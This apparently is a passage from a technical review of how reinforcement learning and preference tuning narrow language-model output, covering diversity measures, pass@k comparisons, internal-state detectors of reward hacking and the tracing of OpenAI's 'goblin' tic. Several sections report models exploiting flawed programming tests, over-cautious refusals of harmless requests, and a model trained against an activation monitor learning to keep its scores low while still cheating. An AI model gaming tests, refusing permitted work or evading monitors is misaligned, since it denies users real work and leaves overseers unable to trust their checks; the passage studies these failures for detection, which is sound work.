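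Preference-tuned models scored much lower than pretrained-only models on embedding diversity but higher on effective semantic diversity. Among valid programs alone, however, they repeated themselves more than models with only supervised fine-tuning. They scored higher overall because they produced many more valid programs. Preference-tuned models also scored higher on the quality-adjusted measure in a similar comparison on 100 creative-writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 mini judging quality and similarity.

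A combined measure can therefore rise while failure (b) gets worse. To detect the failure, a tester needs to report separate figures for the share of acceptable answers, the variety among them, and the combined result.

The exact formula matters too. For their main comparisons, Shypula and colleagues measured the share of program pairs that differ, counting a valid program and a broken one as different. A model that wrote the same valid program 32 times would score 0. If 16 of the 32 were broken instead, the score would rise to 0.52, although the model would still have written only one distinct valid program. Counting distinct valid answers avoids this problem.

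### Problems with checkable answers

When software can check answers, pass@k (the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct) is an indirect test of variety. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 50% at one attempt. At 16 attempts, the first model scores nearly 100%, because its chance of failing a given problem every time is 1 in 65,536, while the second still scores 50%.

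To estimate pass@k, the tester draws *n* attempts at each problem, where *n* is at least *k*, and counts the correct ones, *c*. The unbiased estimate for that problem is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With 4 correct answers in 32 attempts, the estimate of pass@8 is 70%. Treating the observed success rate of 12.5% as exact would give 66%, which is too low on average.

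*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to compare reference models with the same models after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. On mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with few attempts, but the reference models did better with many. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter reference model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

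Mathematics problems often have short numerical answers, so lucky guesses could inflate pass@k. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. The reference model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the reference model's. This helped slightly, but the trained model still fell behind, so sampling settings alone did not explain the loss.

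*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) found that many of these reversals are less certain than they look. Yang re-examined nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, and required statistical evidence both that the trained model was ahead with few attempts and that it was behind with more. At the usual limits on answer length, only one of the nine models met this standard, and only narrowly. None met it after correcting for multiple comparisons.

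The length limit can create or hide a reversal because an unfinished answer counts as wrong. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one reference model hit the limit in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for the trained version, which made training look more helpful than it was. The same pair showed no reversal at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a statistically supported one at 32,000. Yang also found that adding problems improves the precision of the comparison far more than adding attempts at each problem.

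On 1,060 new competition problems with the 32,000-token limit, two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their reference model somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts. The results did not establish a loss for two 7-billion-parameter models. In a separate experiment, Yang trained four versions of a small Qwen model with GRPO. All four fell behind at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096, while a version with supervised fine-tuning remained ahead.

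The real losses came from a few problems. Training made most hard problems easier, but on 2–3% of those that the reference model could sometimes solve, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. For example, the reference model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Even when Yang gave the trained model the start of a correct solution, it usually failed to recover.

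First-attempt accuracy barely reflects lost variety. If a model's success rate on a problem falls from 1% to 0.01%, its average accuracy hardly changes, but its chance of solving that problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 2.5%.

Training can also make new problems solvable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the reference model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a growing number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable. Testers should therefore count gains and losses separately, because an unchanged total can hide both.

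### When a model loses whole methods

First-attempt accuracy can rise as variety falls. Suppose algebra solves 60% of a set of problems, geometry solves the other 40%, and neither method works on the other's problems. A model that chooses between the two at random solves 50% of the problems on the first attempt and nearly 100% within 16 attempts (pass@16). If training makes it choose algebra 90% of the time, its first-attempt accuracy rises to 58%, but its pass@16 falls to 93%.

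Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves more generally that if each method is the only way to solve some problems, any shift in probability between methods that raises average accuracy must lower the success rate on at least one problem. The reference model is certain to overtake the trained one eventually only if, in addition, the hardest problems depend entirely on methods with below-average success.

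The theorem is narrower than the paper's subtitle, which says that every gain at one attempt brings a loss at many attempts. If one method is at least as good as the others on every problem, switching to it causes no such loss. Liu also assumes a fixed set of methods, which rules out training that teaches a new one.

A model that loses methods may eventually become less accurate on its first attempt as well. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) call this strategy collapse. They trained models from the Qwen and Phi families with GRPO and several variants, including two with penalties for moving away from the reference model. Accuracy often improved for a while and then dropped abruptly.

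A strategy can be defined as a group of solutions that training updates tend to strengthen or weaken together. On a set of mathematics problems, these groups largely matched recognisable solution methods. In one theory, training concentrates probability on one strategy, but good accuracy across varied problems requires several, so accuracy must eventually fall. Accuracy need not fall on GPQA, a set of science questions with four choices each, because the theory assumes that different problems have different answers, and many of these questions share one.

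Huang and colleagues calculate an early-warning index from the directions in which sampled answers would push the model's output probabilities. The index is about 1 when the directions are unrelated and rises as they align. In their GRPO training, the index passed their alarm threshold of 1.013 well before accuracy fell. This timing supports their explanation that the loss of strategies caused the drop, but doesn't prove it.

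Stronger evidence comes from a training method the researchers designed to keep several strategies in use. It avoided the drop and outperformed the other methods at every number of attempts tested, up to 128. With Qwen3-4B, the gain in pass@128 on the 2026 AIME was 32.6 percentage points, or about ten of the competition's 30 problems.

### When a model is more varied than people

A model can also be over-dispersed, meaning its answers vary more than those of the people it is supposed to represent. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures both errors with a collision ratio. A collision occurs when two independent answers to the same prompt match, and the ratio is the model's collision probability divided by the human one. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little, and a ratio below 1 means they vary too much.

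Suppose people choose three survey options 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The probability that two of their answers match, called the collision probability, is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. A model that chooses the options 90%, 5% and 5% of the time has a collision probability of 0.815, so the ratio of its value to people's is 2.1. A model that chooses all three equally often has a ratio of 0.88, so its answers are slightly more varied than people's. For longer outputs, the average similarity of two answers can replace the probability of an exact match.

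When four small models were tested on three large social surveys, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, which means their answers were too uniform. On programming problems, the ratios compared the structures of model-written and human-written programs. They ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers and others were less varied. Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios closer to 1, whether they started above or below it.

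These results are a reason to include a human baseline even when the reference model is available. If the reference model was over-dispersed, a fall in variety after training may have brought the model closer to people. But a ratio of 1 does not show that the model gives each answer as often as people do. In the survey example, a model that chose the options 20%, 30% and 50% of the time would have a ratio of exactly 1, even though it favoured the option people chose least.

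## Detecting over-optimisation from inside the model during training

The tests in the last two sections examine finished answers. A developer who controls the training can also look inside the models. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Detectors based on hidden states can check every answer during training without a human panel or a second judge, and some can locate the passage where a problem starts. Someone who can only send prompts to a finished product can't use these detectors, because they require access to the model's internals.

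### A reward model that keeps fewer details

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that uses the internal state of a reward model. An ordinary reward model condenses a prompt and an answer into a hidden state and calculates the score from it. That hidden state also contains many details unrelated to the answer's quality.

Their version adds an information bottleneck, a narrow stage of 128 or 256 numbers through which all the information used for the score must pass. The reward model gives each number a mean and a variance, then draws a value at random from that normal distribution. Its training objective is

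accuracy in predicting raters' preferences − weight × KL divergence of these distributions from a standard normal distribution

To record a detail about an answer, the reward model has to move at least one distribution away from the standard normal, which the second term penalises. Training therefore keeps a detail only if it helps predict which answer raters preferred by enough to outweigh the penalty.

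The bottleneck can't reliably remove a bias that the raters share. If they consistently favour long answers, length helps predict their choices, so the bottleneck may retain it. Even so, Miao and colleagues found that language models trained with a bottlenecked reward model wrote much shorter answers than those trained with an ordinary one.

### Turning distance into an alarm

At the bottleneck, answers that exploited the score looked unlike the reference model's answers. The detector measures this difference in five steps.

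1. Collect answers from the reference model and record their representations, meaning their numbers at the bottleneck.
2. Calculate the mean μ of these representations and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the numbers vary together.
3. For each answer from the model in training, with representation s, calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance, (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).
4. Convert this into a p-value, the probability that a normal answer would be at least as far away. If the reference representations follow a multivariate normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the representation has numbers.
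5. Report the share of answers with a p-value below 0.01. Miao and colleagues call this share the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP).

The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much normal answers vary in each direction. Suppose a representation has only two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An answer 2 units from the mean on the first number is one standard deviation away, which is ordinary (p = 0.61). An answer 2 units from the mean on the second number is four standard deviations away (p = 0.0003). Straight-line distance would treat the two answers as equally unusual. When Miao and colleagues tried straight-line distance, hacked and normal answers overlapped heavily.

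At a threshold of 0.01, the test flags about 10 of every 1,000 normal answers by chance and rarely flags more than 20. If a later checkpoint has 60 flagged answers in 1,000, chance is not a plausible explanation. Around 10 of those 60 may still be harmless, so the developer should read the flagged answers before deciding what has gone wrong.

### How well the alarm worked

Miao and colleagues tested the method on four language models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5), each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using prompts from 15 datasets. They used GPT-4 to label answers as "hacked" based on severe repetition, overly cautious refusals of harmless requests, and content that strayed far from the question. These are examples of failure (a).

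On every model and dataset, the answers GPT-4 labelled as hacked lay far from the reference answers, while the trained models' other answers mostly stayed close. When an ordinary reward model supplied the score, MOP was low early in training and rose sharply later. GPT-4 also rated the models' answers lower in the later stages. In a test with Llama 2, using MOP to decide when to stop training produced a better model than adding a KL penalty.

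The bottleneck model can monitor training while a different reward model scores the answers, as in these runs. An ordinary reward model would be a poor monitor, because outliers among its internal representations did not reliably correspond to hacked answers. A developer who wants this kind of monitoring therefore has to train a bottleneck reward model.

The main weakness of the evidence is that GPT-4 supplied both the labels and the quality ratings. If text written to mislead judges fooled GPT-4, as happened to GPT-4.1 in an earlier example, GPT-4 would have labelled that text normal, and the experiment could not show whether the detector had missed it.

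Miao and colleagues also used the distance as a training penalty (covered in a later section), and MOP stayed low in those runs. This is only weak evidence that hacking had stopped, because the training directly reduced the distance used to calculate MOP.

### Unusual answers and bad answers

The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an answer is, not how bad it is. Suppose the reference model solves mathematics problems without showing its working, and training teaches it to explain each step clearly. The answers improve, but they may also become outliers. The bottleneck doesn't prevent this, since it keeps the features raters care about, and a much better answer should differ in those features. Good answers mostly stayed close to the reference in these experiments, but the experiments used small models and familiar chatbot tasks. After an alarm, a developer should ask a held-out judge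 to compare flagged answers with unflagged ones.

The expected false alarm rate of 1% may also be wrong, because real representations need not follow a normal distribution. Miao and colleagues dealt with this by discarding samples outside a high-probability region, which makes the rest look closer to normally distributed. But discarding the most unusual reference answers also understates how much ordinary answers vary, so later ordinary answers can look too distant.

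Even when the data are normally distributed, the test can flag too many answers if the reference sample is small. With 128 numbers per answer and 1,000 reference answers, the estimated covariance matrix fits the sample too closely, and the chi-squared test would flag about 14% of new answers from the same distribution instead of 1%, so 60 flags in 1,000 would be no cause for alarm. Running the detector on a fresh set of answers from the reference model solves this, because the share it flags can be used as the baseline.

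The detector can also miss mode collapse. If the reference model often named cats "Miso", the name is a typical answer, so a trained model that gives it every time produces no outliers. An unusually low MOP might be a clue, because if the true rate of false alarms is 1%, the chance of seeing no flags in 1,000 independent answers is only about 1 in 23,000. But a model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt can still have a normal MOP, because its answers differ between prompts. The diversity measures in the previous section test for collapse much more directly.

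### Energy loss in the final layer

The same research group proposed a simpler signal that comes from the language model itself and needs no special reward model. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the energy of a hidden state as the sum of the absolute values of its numbers. Energy loss is the energy entering a layer minus the energy leaving it, averaged over all the tokens in an answer. If a token's hidden state is (3, −2, 1) entering the layer and (2, −1, 1) leaving it, the energy falls from 6 to 4, a loss of 2.

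They tracked this quantity in the final layer of four language models trained for dialogue and summarisation. It gradually rose during reinforcement learning, and rose most for the answers that GPT-4 labelled as hacked. People agreed with more than 95% of these labels.

Energy loss rises even in answers that are fine, so only an "excessive" rise indicates hacking. There is no universal threshold for "excessive", and developers would have to label some of their own system's answers to find a useful one.

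Miao and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the connection. Rising energy loss lowers an upper limit on the mutual information between prompt and answer, which measures how much the answer depends on the prompt. For example, the model that steered every story towards a wedding gave answers that depended only weakly on the prompt.

The theory has two gaps. Lowering the upper limit on how much an answer depends on the conversation doesn't necessarily lower the dependence itself, and the result holds only while energy loss is below a certain threshold, above which the limit rises again. The researchers therefore also measured the dependence directly, by checking how much easier an answer was to predict when the preceding conversation was visible. Answers with excessive energy loss did depend less on the conversation.

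### Entropy, length and the spread of rewards

Developers can record several simpler signals with almost no extra computation. One is entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy can fall because the model is collapsing or because it has learned the task and become more confident. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains agents to carry out long research tasks, therefore treats a sustained fall as collapse only if the reward has also stopped improving.

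Stable entropy can be misleading too. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe "template collapse", in which a model's reasoning still varies between attempts but no longer depends on the problem. They use a standard identity:

total variety in reasoning = mutual information between problem and reasoning + variety within each problem

Entropy monitoring measures only the last term. Suppose a model picks at random from 16 stock passages of reasoning, whatever the problem. The entropy within each problem is ln 16, or about 2.8 nats, which looks healthy, but the mutual information between problem and reasoning is zero.

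To detect this, Wang and colleagues take a batch of problems and calculate how probable each piece of reasoning is given each problem in the batch. They then count how often the problem that produced the reasoning gives it the highest probability. In a batch of 64, reasoning that ignores the problem would be matched correctly only 1.6% of the time. A related measure of mutual information had a modest correlation of 0.39 with final task performance, while the correlations for entropy had the wrong sign, at between −0.11 and −0.14.

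The spread of rewards is informative because algorithms such as GRPO train a model by comparing several answers to the same prompt. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from the comparison, and any remaining training pressure comes from terms such as the KL penalty. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, advises developers to watch the spread and the share of prompts with no spread, instead of relying on the training loss.

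This signal sometimes gives early warning. In one run in *RAGEN* (2025), an earlier study of agents in simple games, the spread fell sharply at step 40 and the average reward collapsed at step 90. In another run, on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, both fell together near step 10, so there was no warning. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a worse case, in which agents received an extra reward for accurate predictions. The spread of that reward persisted as collapse approached and reached zero only once the agent was stuck in a fixed loop. By then, the task provided no signal that could help it escape.

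Scores with no spread can also mean the model is succeeding. The spread is zero whether all eight answers are correct and score 1 or all eight are wrong and score 0, so the developer needs to check the average score as well.

Length is the easiest signal to record, and many developers watch for answers that grow longer without improving, but this can miss over-cautious answers, which may be short. In the energy-loss experiments, a length penalty made training more stable, yet quality still declined in the later stages, partly because length doesn't capture excessive caution. Reasoning can also get shorter as it deteriorates. In one of the Sokoban experiments in *RAGEN*, average reasoning length fell from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps, which an alarm only for growing length would have missed.

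### A monitor prepared before the problem appears

A more targeted approach is to train a classifier to recognise the internal activity that accompanies reward hacking. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains one version of a model on examples of hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then uses their hidden states to build a monitor that works token by token. This method requires a model that already hacks. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) investigate whether a developer could prepare a monitor before a model starts hacking.

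They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in a programming environment where flaws in the automatic tests let a model earn the reward without solving the problem. The original model almost never exploited these flaws, but after 360 steps of reinforcement learning it did so frequently. To build the monitor, the researchers had another language model write solutions that used an exploit, solutions that considered one but rejected it, and ordinary honest solutions. They then ran these texts through the original model and recorded its hidden states.

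The monitor compresses the hidden states up to each token into a short list of numbers. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained it to predict how this list would change at the next token and to identify the passages where the text committed to an exploit. They then froze the monitor and applied it to 553 answers that the model produced after reinforcement learning.

The monitor flagged all 278 answers that fixed rules had labelled as hacked, and 14 of the other 275. A language-model judge found hacking-related passages in ten of those 14. In one, the model had decided to cheat but stopped before writing any code, so the false-alarm count may be somewhat too high. For single tokens, the area under the ROC curve was 0.995, which means a random hacking token scored higher than a random non-hacking one 99.5% of the time. This figure excludes passages that only consider an exploit, which are among the hardest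 to classify.

The monitor may also give early warning of hacking. In a version trained without hacking labels, internal activity moved towards patterns associated with hacking before the first token labelled as hacking. However, some of the earlier text already discussed exploits, so a careful reader might have noticed the same change.

These results are excellent, but they cover only one model and one kind of cheating, which the researchers had anticipated. They chose the alarm threshold after inspecting some of the later model's output, so the test was not entirely blind. Half of the test answers were hacked, which makes alarms look more reliable than they would be early in training, when fewer answers are hacked. If 10 of 1,000 answers were hacked and the error rates stayed the same, the monitor would catch all 10 but also raise about 50 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six would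 be correct.

### When the monitor becomes part of training

Training a model to avoid setting off an accurate monitor can stop the monitor from detecting hacking. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried two ways of training against a monitor, one of which added the monitor's score directly to the training loss. With that method, hacking fell at first but returned in most runs. By the end, the monitors no longer raised alarms even for answers already known to be hacked. The model had learned to produce low monitor scores without learning to stop cheating.

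The other method used the monitor only to lower the reward for suspicious answers, without adjusting the model through the monitor's calculations. Hacking stayed rare in all three runs, and the monitor still detected nearly all of the known hacked answers. Ustaomeroglu and Qu don't know whether this would last through much longer training.

In both cases the monitor has become part of the proxy score, so a lack of alarms is no longer independent evidence that the model is behaving well. A developer who trains with one monitor needs another check that is not used in training, such as a held-out judge or a second monitor built from different data.

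## Finding which part of training caused the problem

The tests described so far can show that a system's output has become worse or more uniform. To correct the fault, a developer also needs to know which reward, dataset or training stage caused it. In April 2026, OpenAI published an investigation that traced one odd habit to one reward, and researchers at the University of Sheffield published one that measured variety in the output of an open family of models after each stage of training.

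### A habit traced to one reward

After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation that followed. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the staff checking the model for verbal tics to include those words. Since the launch, use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

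No evaluation score had dropped, because a single "little goblin" doesn't harm an answer, and the increase did not look alarming at the time. The check also required someone to guess which words to look for. Software can remove the need to guess by comparing the frequency of every word in two releases and listing the largest increases.

Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI split them by the personality setting users had chosen in ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives 26.7 for Nerdy (66.7 / 2.5) and 0.34 for everything else (33.3 / 97.5), so the word was about 78 times as common per response with the Nerdy setting.

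This result made it unlikely that the cause was a fashion for goblins across the internet, which would have affected all the settings more evenly. But it did not yet show that training was at fault. The Nerdy personality came from a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before the user's message. The prompt asked for playful language and enjoyment of the world's strangeness, and a model might follow those instructions by mentioning goblins even if no reward had ever favoured them.

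OpenAI suspected training because mentions of goblins grew from release to release. A developer could test this by giving the same system prompt to an older release. If the prompt alone were responsible, the older model should mention goblins about as often as the new one.

### Comparing rewards for the same task

The next step needs no new data, because reinforcement learning already produces many scored answers to each task. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs to the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

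Matching outputs by task prevents a common error. Suppose a model writes 100 fantasy stories, which all score 0.8, and 100 accounting reports, which all score 0.6. Half the stories mention goblins and none of the reports do. Outputs with goblins then average 0.8 and outputs without them average 0.67, although the word has no effect on any score. Comparing stories only with stories gives the correct difference of zero.

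The 76.2% figure is harder to judge because OpenAI does not say how many datasets there were or how large the differences were. At least 21 datasets are needed to produce this percentage, with the reward favouring creatures in 16 of them. If the words made no difference and the datasets were independent, a reward would favour creatures in at least 16 of 21 datasets about 1.3% of the time. That seems convincing if only one reward is checked, but an investigator who checked 20 unrelated rewards would have nearly a one in four chance of finding at least one such result by luck. The comparison is therefore worth repeating on new outputs for any reward that stands out.

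Outputs that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward may favour the playfulness. OpenAI writes that it gave high rewards to creature metaphors, but also that it rewarded a playful style in which some examples contained the tic. To find out whether the word or the style is being rewarded, a developer can replace the goblin with an ordinary comparison, leave the rest of the answer unchanged and score it again, much as in the earlier rephrasing test. If the score falls, the reward favours the word itself. If it doesn't, the word is probably spreading along with a rewarded style, and another tic may replace it if it is banned.

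### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without it. OpenAI tracked the rate of mentions with and without the prompt during training. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although the rate without the prompt was much lower. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. A separate cause could also have raised both rates in parallel, so this conclusion depends partly on the reward comparison.

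Small experiments can test for transfer more directly. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes fine-tuning experiments on a goblin habit and on cheating on programming tests. The training conditions include the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the opening of the Nerdy prompt, a string of random characters and no system prompt. A developer can use a similar design to train a habit under one prompt and check for it under prompts not used in training.

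OpenAI then searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which a reward makes such words more common in the model's answers, some of those answers become fine-tuning examples, and training on them makes the words more common still. GPT-5.5 could therefore have learned the habit partly by imitating these examples.

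The search also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A simple count of animal names would not have distinguished tics from legitimate uses.

### Why the next model still had it

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. Retiring the personality reduced mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had begun before anyone found the cause.

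As a stopgap, the company added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for creatures clearly relevant to the request. The instruction suppresses the symptom in one product without changing what the model has learned.

The habit persisted in GPT-5.5, so users' choice of personality can't fully explain it. This doesn't show how much of the habit came from the reward and how much from the fine-tuning examples. OpenAI removed both, so a later model that didn't mention goblins wouldn't settle this either. The case is a good example of how to trace a habit that training added, but it isn't evidence of a general loss of variety, because OpenAI counted words and didn't measure whether answers to the same prompt had become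 more alike.

### Measuring variety after every stage

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) is the best example of tracing a measured loss. It studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released the training data and a checkpoint from each stage of post-training. The researchers tested 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions on which people's values differ. Each model gave 16 answers to every prompt, and the main measure was the average embedding distance between them. The researchers removed any written reasoning before comparing the final answers.

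All the models came from the same pretrained model by one of three routes:

- **Think** learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used direct alignment method, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.
- **Instruct** went through the same kinds of training, but its fine-tuning examples came from more sources, including several GPT models, and contained no reasoning.
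- **RL-Zero** consists of six models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

The table shows the change at each stage, in percentage points of the pretrained model's semantic diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
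| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

Instruct's supervised fine-tuning started from the Think model, which had already lost 62 points, rather than from the pretrained model. It raised diversity from 38% of the original level to 62%. The −38 in the table combines the earlier loss with this partial recovery, so it does not measure damage from Instruct's own fine-tuning. Karouzos and colleagues think the wider range of sources probably explains the recovery, though they acknowledge that retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own.

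The order of the stages also affects the comparison, because DPO had less variety left to remove from Think than from Instruct. It removed about 11% of what remained in Think (4 of 38 points) and 37% in Instruct (23 of 62). Instruct still lost more, but by a smaller ratio than the table suggests.

The choice of baseline can also reverse the conclusion. With the supervised fine-tuned model as the baseline, later training removed 45% of Instruct's diversity and none of Think's. That correctly describes the effect of score-driven training, but it misses the largest loss on the Think route, which happened earlier. To find the source of a loss, developers need measurements going back to the pretrained model.

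Averages hide large differences between tasks. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, Instruct had lost 73 points of diversity by the end of supervised fine-tuning and lost only 4 more in DPO. On CRUXEval, which asks models to work out what a program does, it lost 9 points by the end of supervised fine-tuning and 63 in DPO. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, DPO increased Instruct's diversity by 21 points and reinforcement learning then reduced it by 37. A developer investigating repetitive stories should measure the diversity of stories, because a different stage may be responsible in other tasks.

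### Varied wording, similar ideas

Post-trained models often expressed similar ideas in varied language. On a story-writing task, the Think model's lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The pretrained model's lexical score may have been low partly because it repeated phrases within a single story, which the measure counts along with repetition between stories. A developer who tracked only wording would still have thought that training had made the stories more varied.

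The stories also improved. GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, preferred stories from the final Think and Instruct models to the pretrained model's about 97% of the time. Karouzos and colleagues therefore asked how much of the lost variety had been mistakes. On tasks with checkable answers, they compared diversity among all answers with diversity among only the correct ones. If diversity falls just as much among correct answers, the model now gives a narrower range of them, but if it falls only when wrong answers are included, training has mainly removed errors.

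The share of the diversity loss that remained among correct answers varied by task. It was about 83% on a test of following precise instructions, 57–64% in mathematics, and less than 10% on the coding benchmark HumanEval. There, the average distance between all programs fell from 0.411 in the pretrained model to 0.093 in the final Instruct model, but among correct programs it fell only from 0.123 to 0.091. The pretrained model solved few of these problems, so its figure for correct programs comes from a small part of the benchmark.

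That result does not extend to all programming. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, the Think model's correct answers did become more alike, with a measure of how much their structure differs falling from 0.93 to 0.59.

### Ruling out the answer format

Think models reason before they answer, and this format might have narrowed their answers. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by giving the models an empty reasoning section, so they answered immediately. Semantic diversity stayed low on most tasks, while accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and by 32 on HumanEval. They conclude that the narrowing is in the models' weights and that changing the format will not undo it.

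Their own measurements for summarisation don't fit this conclusion. On TL;DR, which asks for summaries of Reddit posts, switching off the reasoning doubled the final Think model's embedding distance from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the pretrained model's 0.353. But the judge preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries only 12.5% of the time without reasoning, down from 38% with it. Much of the recovered variety may therefore consist of poor summaries. Testing different formats and settings before blaming training is still worthwhile, because it takes much less compute than retraining.

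### When a model cannot change its answer

A user who calls a model rigid may mean that it takes the same approach by default, or that it keeps doing so even when asked for another. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) calls the first problem default collapse and the second loss of steerability. A model that recommends meat dishes until it learns that the user is vegan has a narrow default but remains steerable. If it still recommends meat after learning this, it has lost steerability.

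The researchers trained models on everyday decisions from CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about cultural values. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question has two reasonable answers, one from each end of one of six scales, such as individualism to collectivism. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of each scale, making 12 versions of each model. They tested these on new questions, including some about work and family, which were absent from training.

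With Llama 3.1, supervised fine-tuning alone produced an almost total collapse:

| Share of new questions on which the model | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Followed instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Identified which answer matched each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

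The last column shows the effect of a further round of training, in which the models only had to identify which answer expressed a given viewpoint. This restored their ability to take either side, although they still usually chose the trained side when given no instruction. A developer may therefore be able to repair steerability without changing the default. But the training questions were worded similarly to the steering instructions, so the models may partly have learned to handle that kind of prompt.

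The collapse was much milder when the models wrote their own answers instead of choosing between two. Dierking and colleagues had a language model rate these answers from 1 to 7, with 7 meaning full agreement with the requested side and 4 meaning balance. When they asked for the side that training opposed, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12. The models still leaned towards the requested side, so a tester who used only multiple-choice questions would have overestimated the loss.

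Training against a score had similar effects. With a reward model trained on unanimous preferences, the models chose the trained side by default 52% of the time at β = 0.2 and 92% at β = 0.001. (The paper uses β for the reciprocal of this quantity.) At β = 0.001, a reward model trained on preferences split 75/25 produced a default of 93%, and one trained on a 55/45 split produced 70%. This amplification is in the direction that Slocum and colleagues' formula predicts for the best possible model, but is weaker. In separate experiments with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 and fell below 25% at β = 0.05.

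These experiments deliberately pushed models towards one side of every question, which ordinary post-training does not do. In a further test on political survey questions, supervised fine-tuning reduced steerability only from 46% to 31%, partly because steerability was already low. The results show that one-sided examples can make a model rigid without any reward, but not how often this happens in commercial systems.

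### How far reward optimisation is to blame

On Olmo 3's Think route, nearly all the loss of diversity occurred before the model received any reward, and the models trained by reinforcement learning alone kept 93% of their diversity. Although maximising even an accurate score can reduce variety, as an earlier section showed, reward optimisation is not necessarily the main cause in practice. A developer who finds repetitive output should therefore examine the fine-tuning examples as closely as the reward.

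The RL-Zero result is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because most of those models had changed little. On GSM8K, they solved between 50% and 61% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the pretrained model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Training that barely improves a model may preserve its variety only because it leaves the model mostly unchanged. One run, however, raised first-attempt success on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 1.6% to 66.5%. Its programs as a whole remained about as varied as before, but the correct ones became somewhat more alike.

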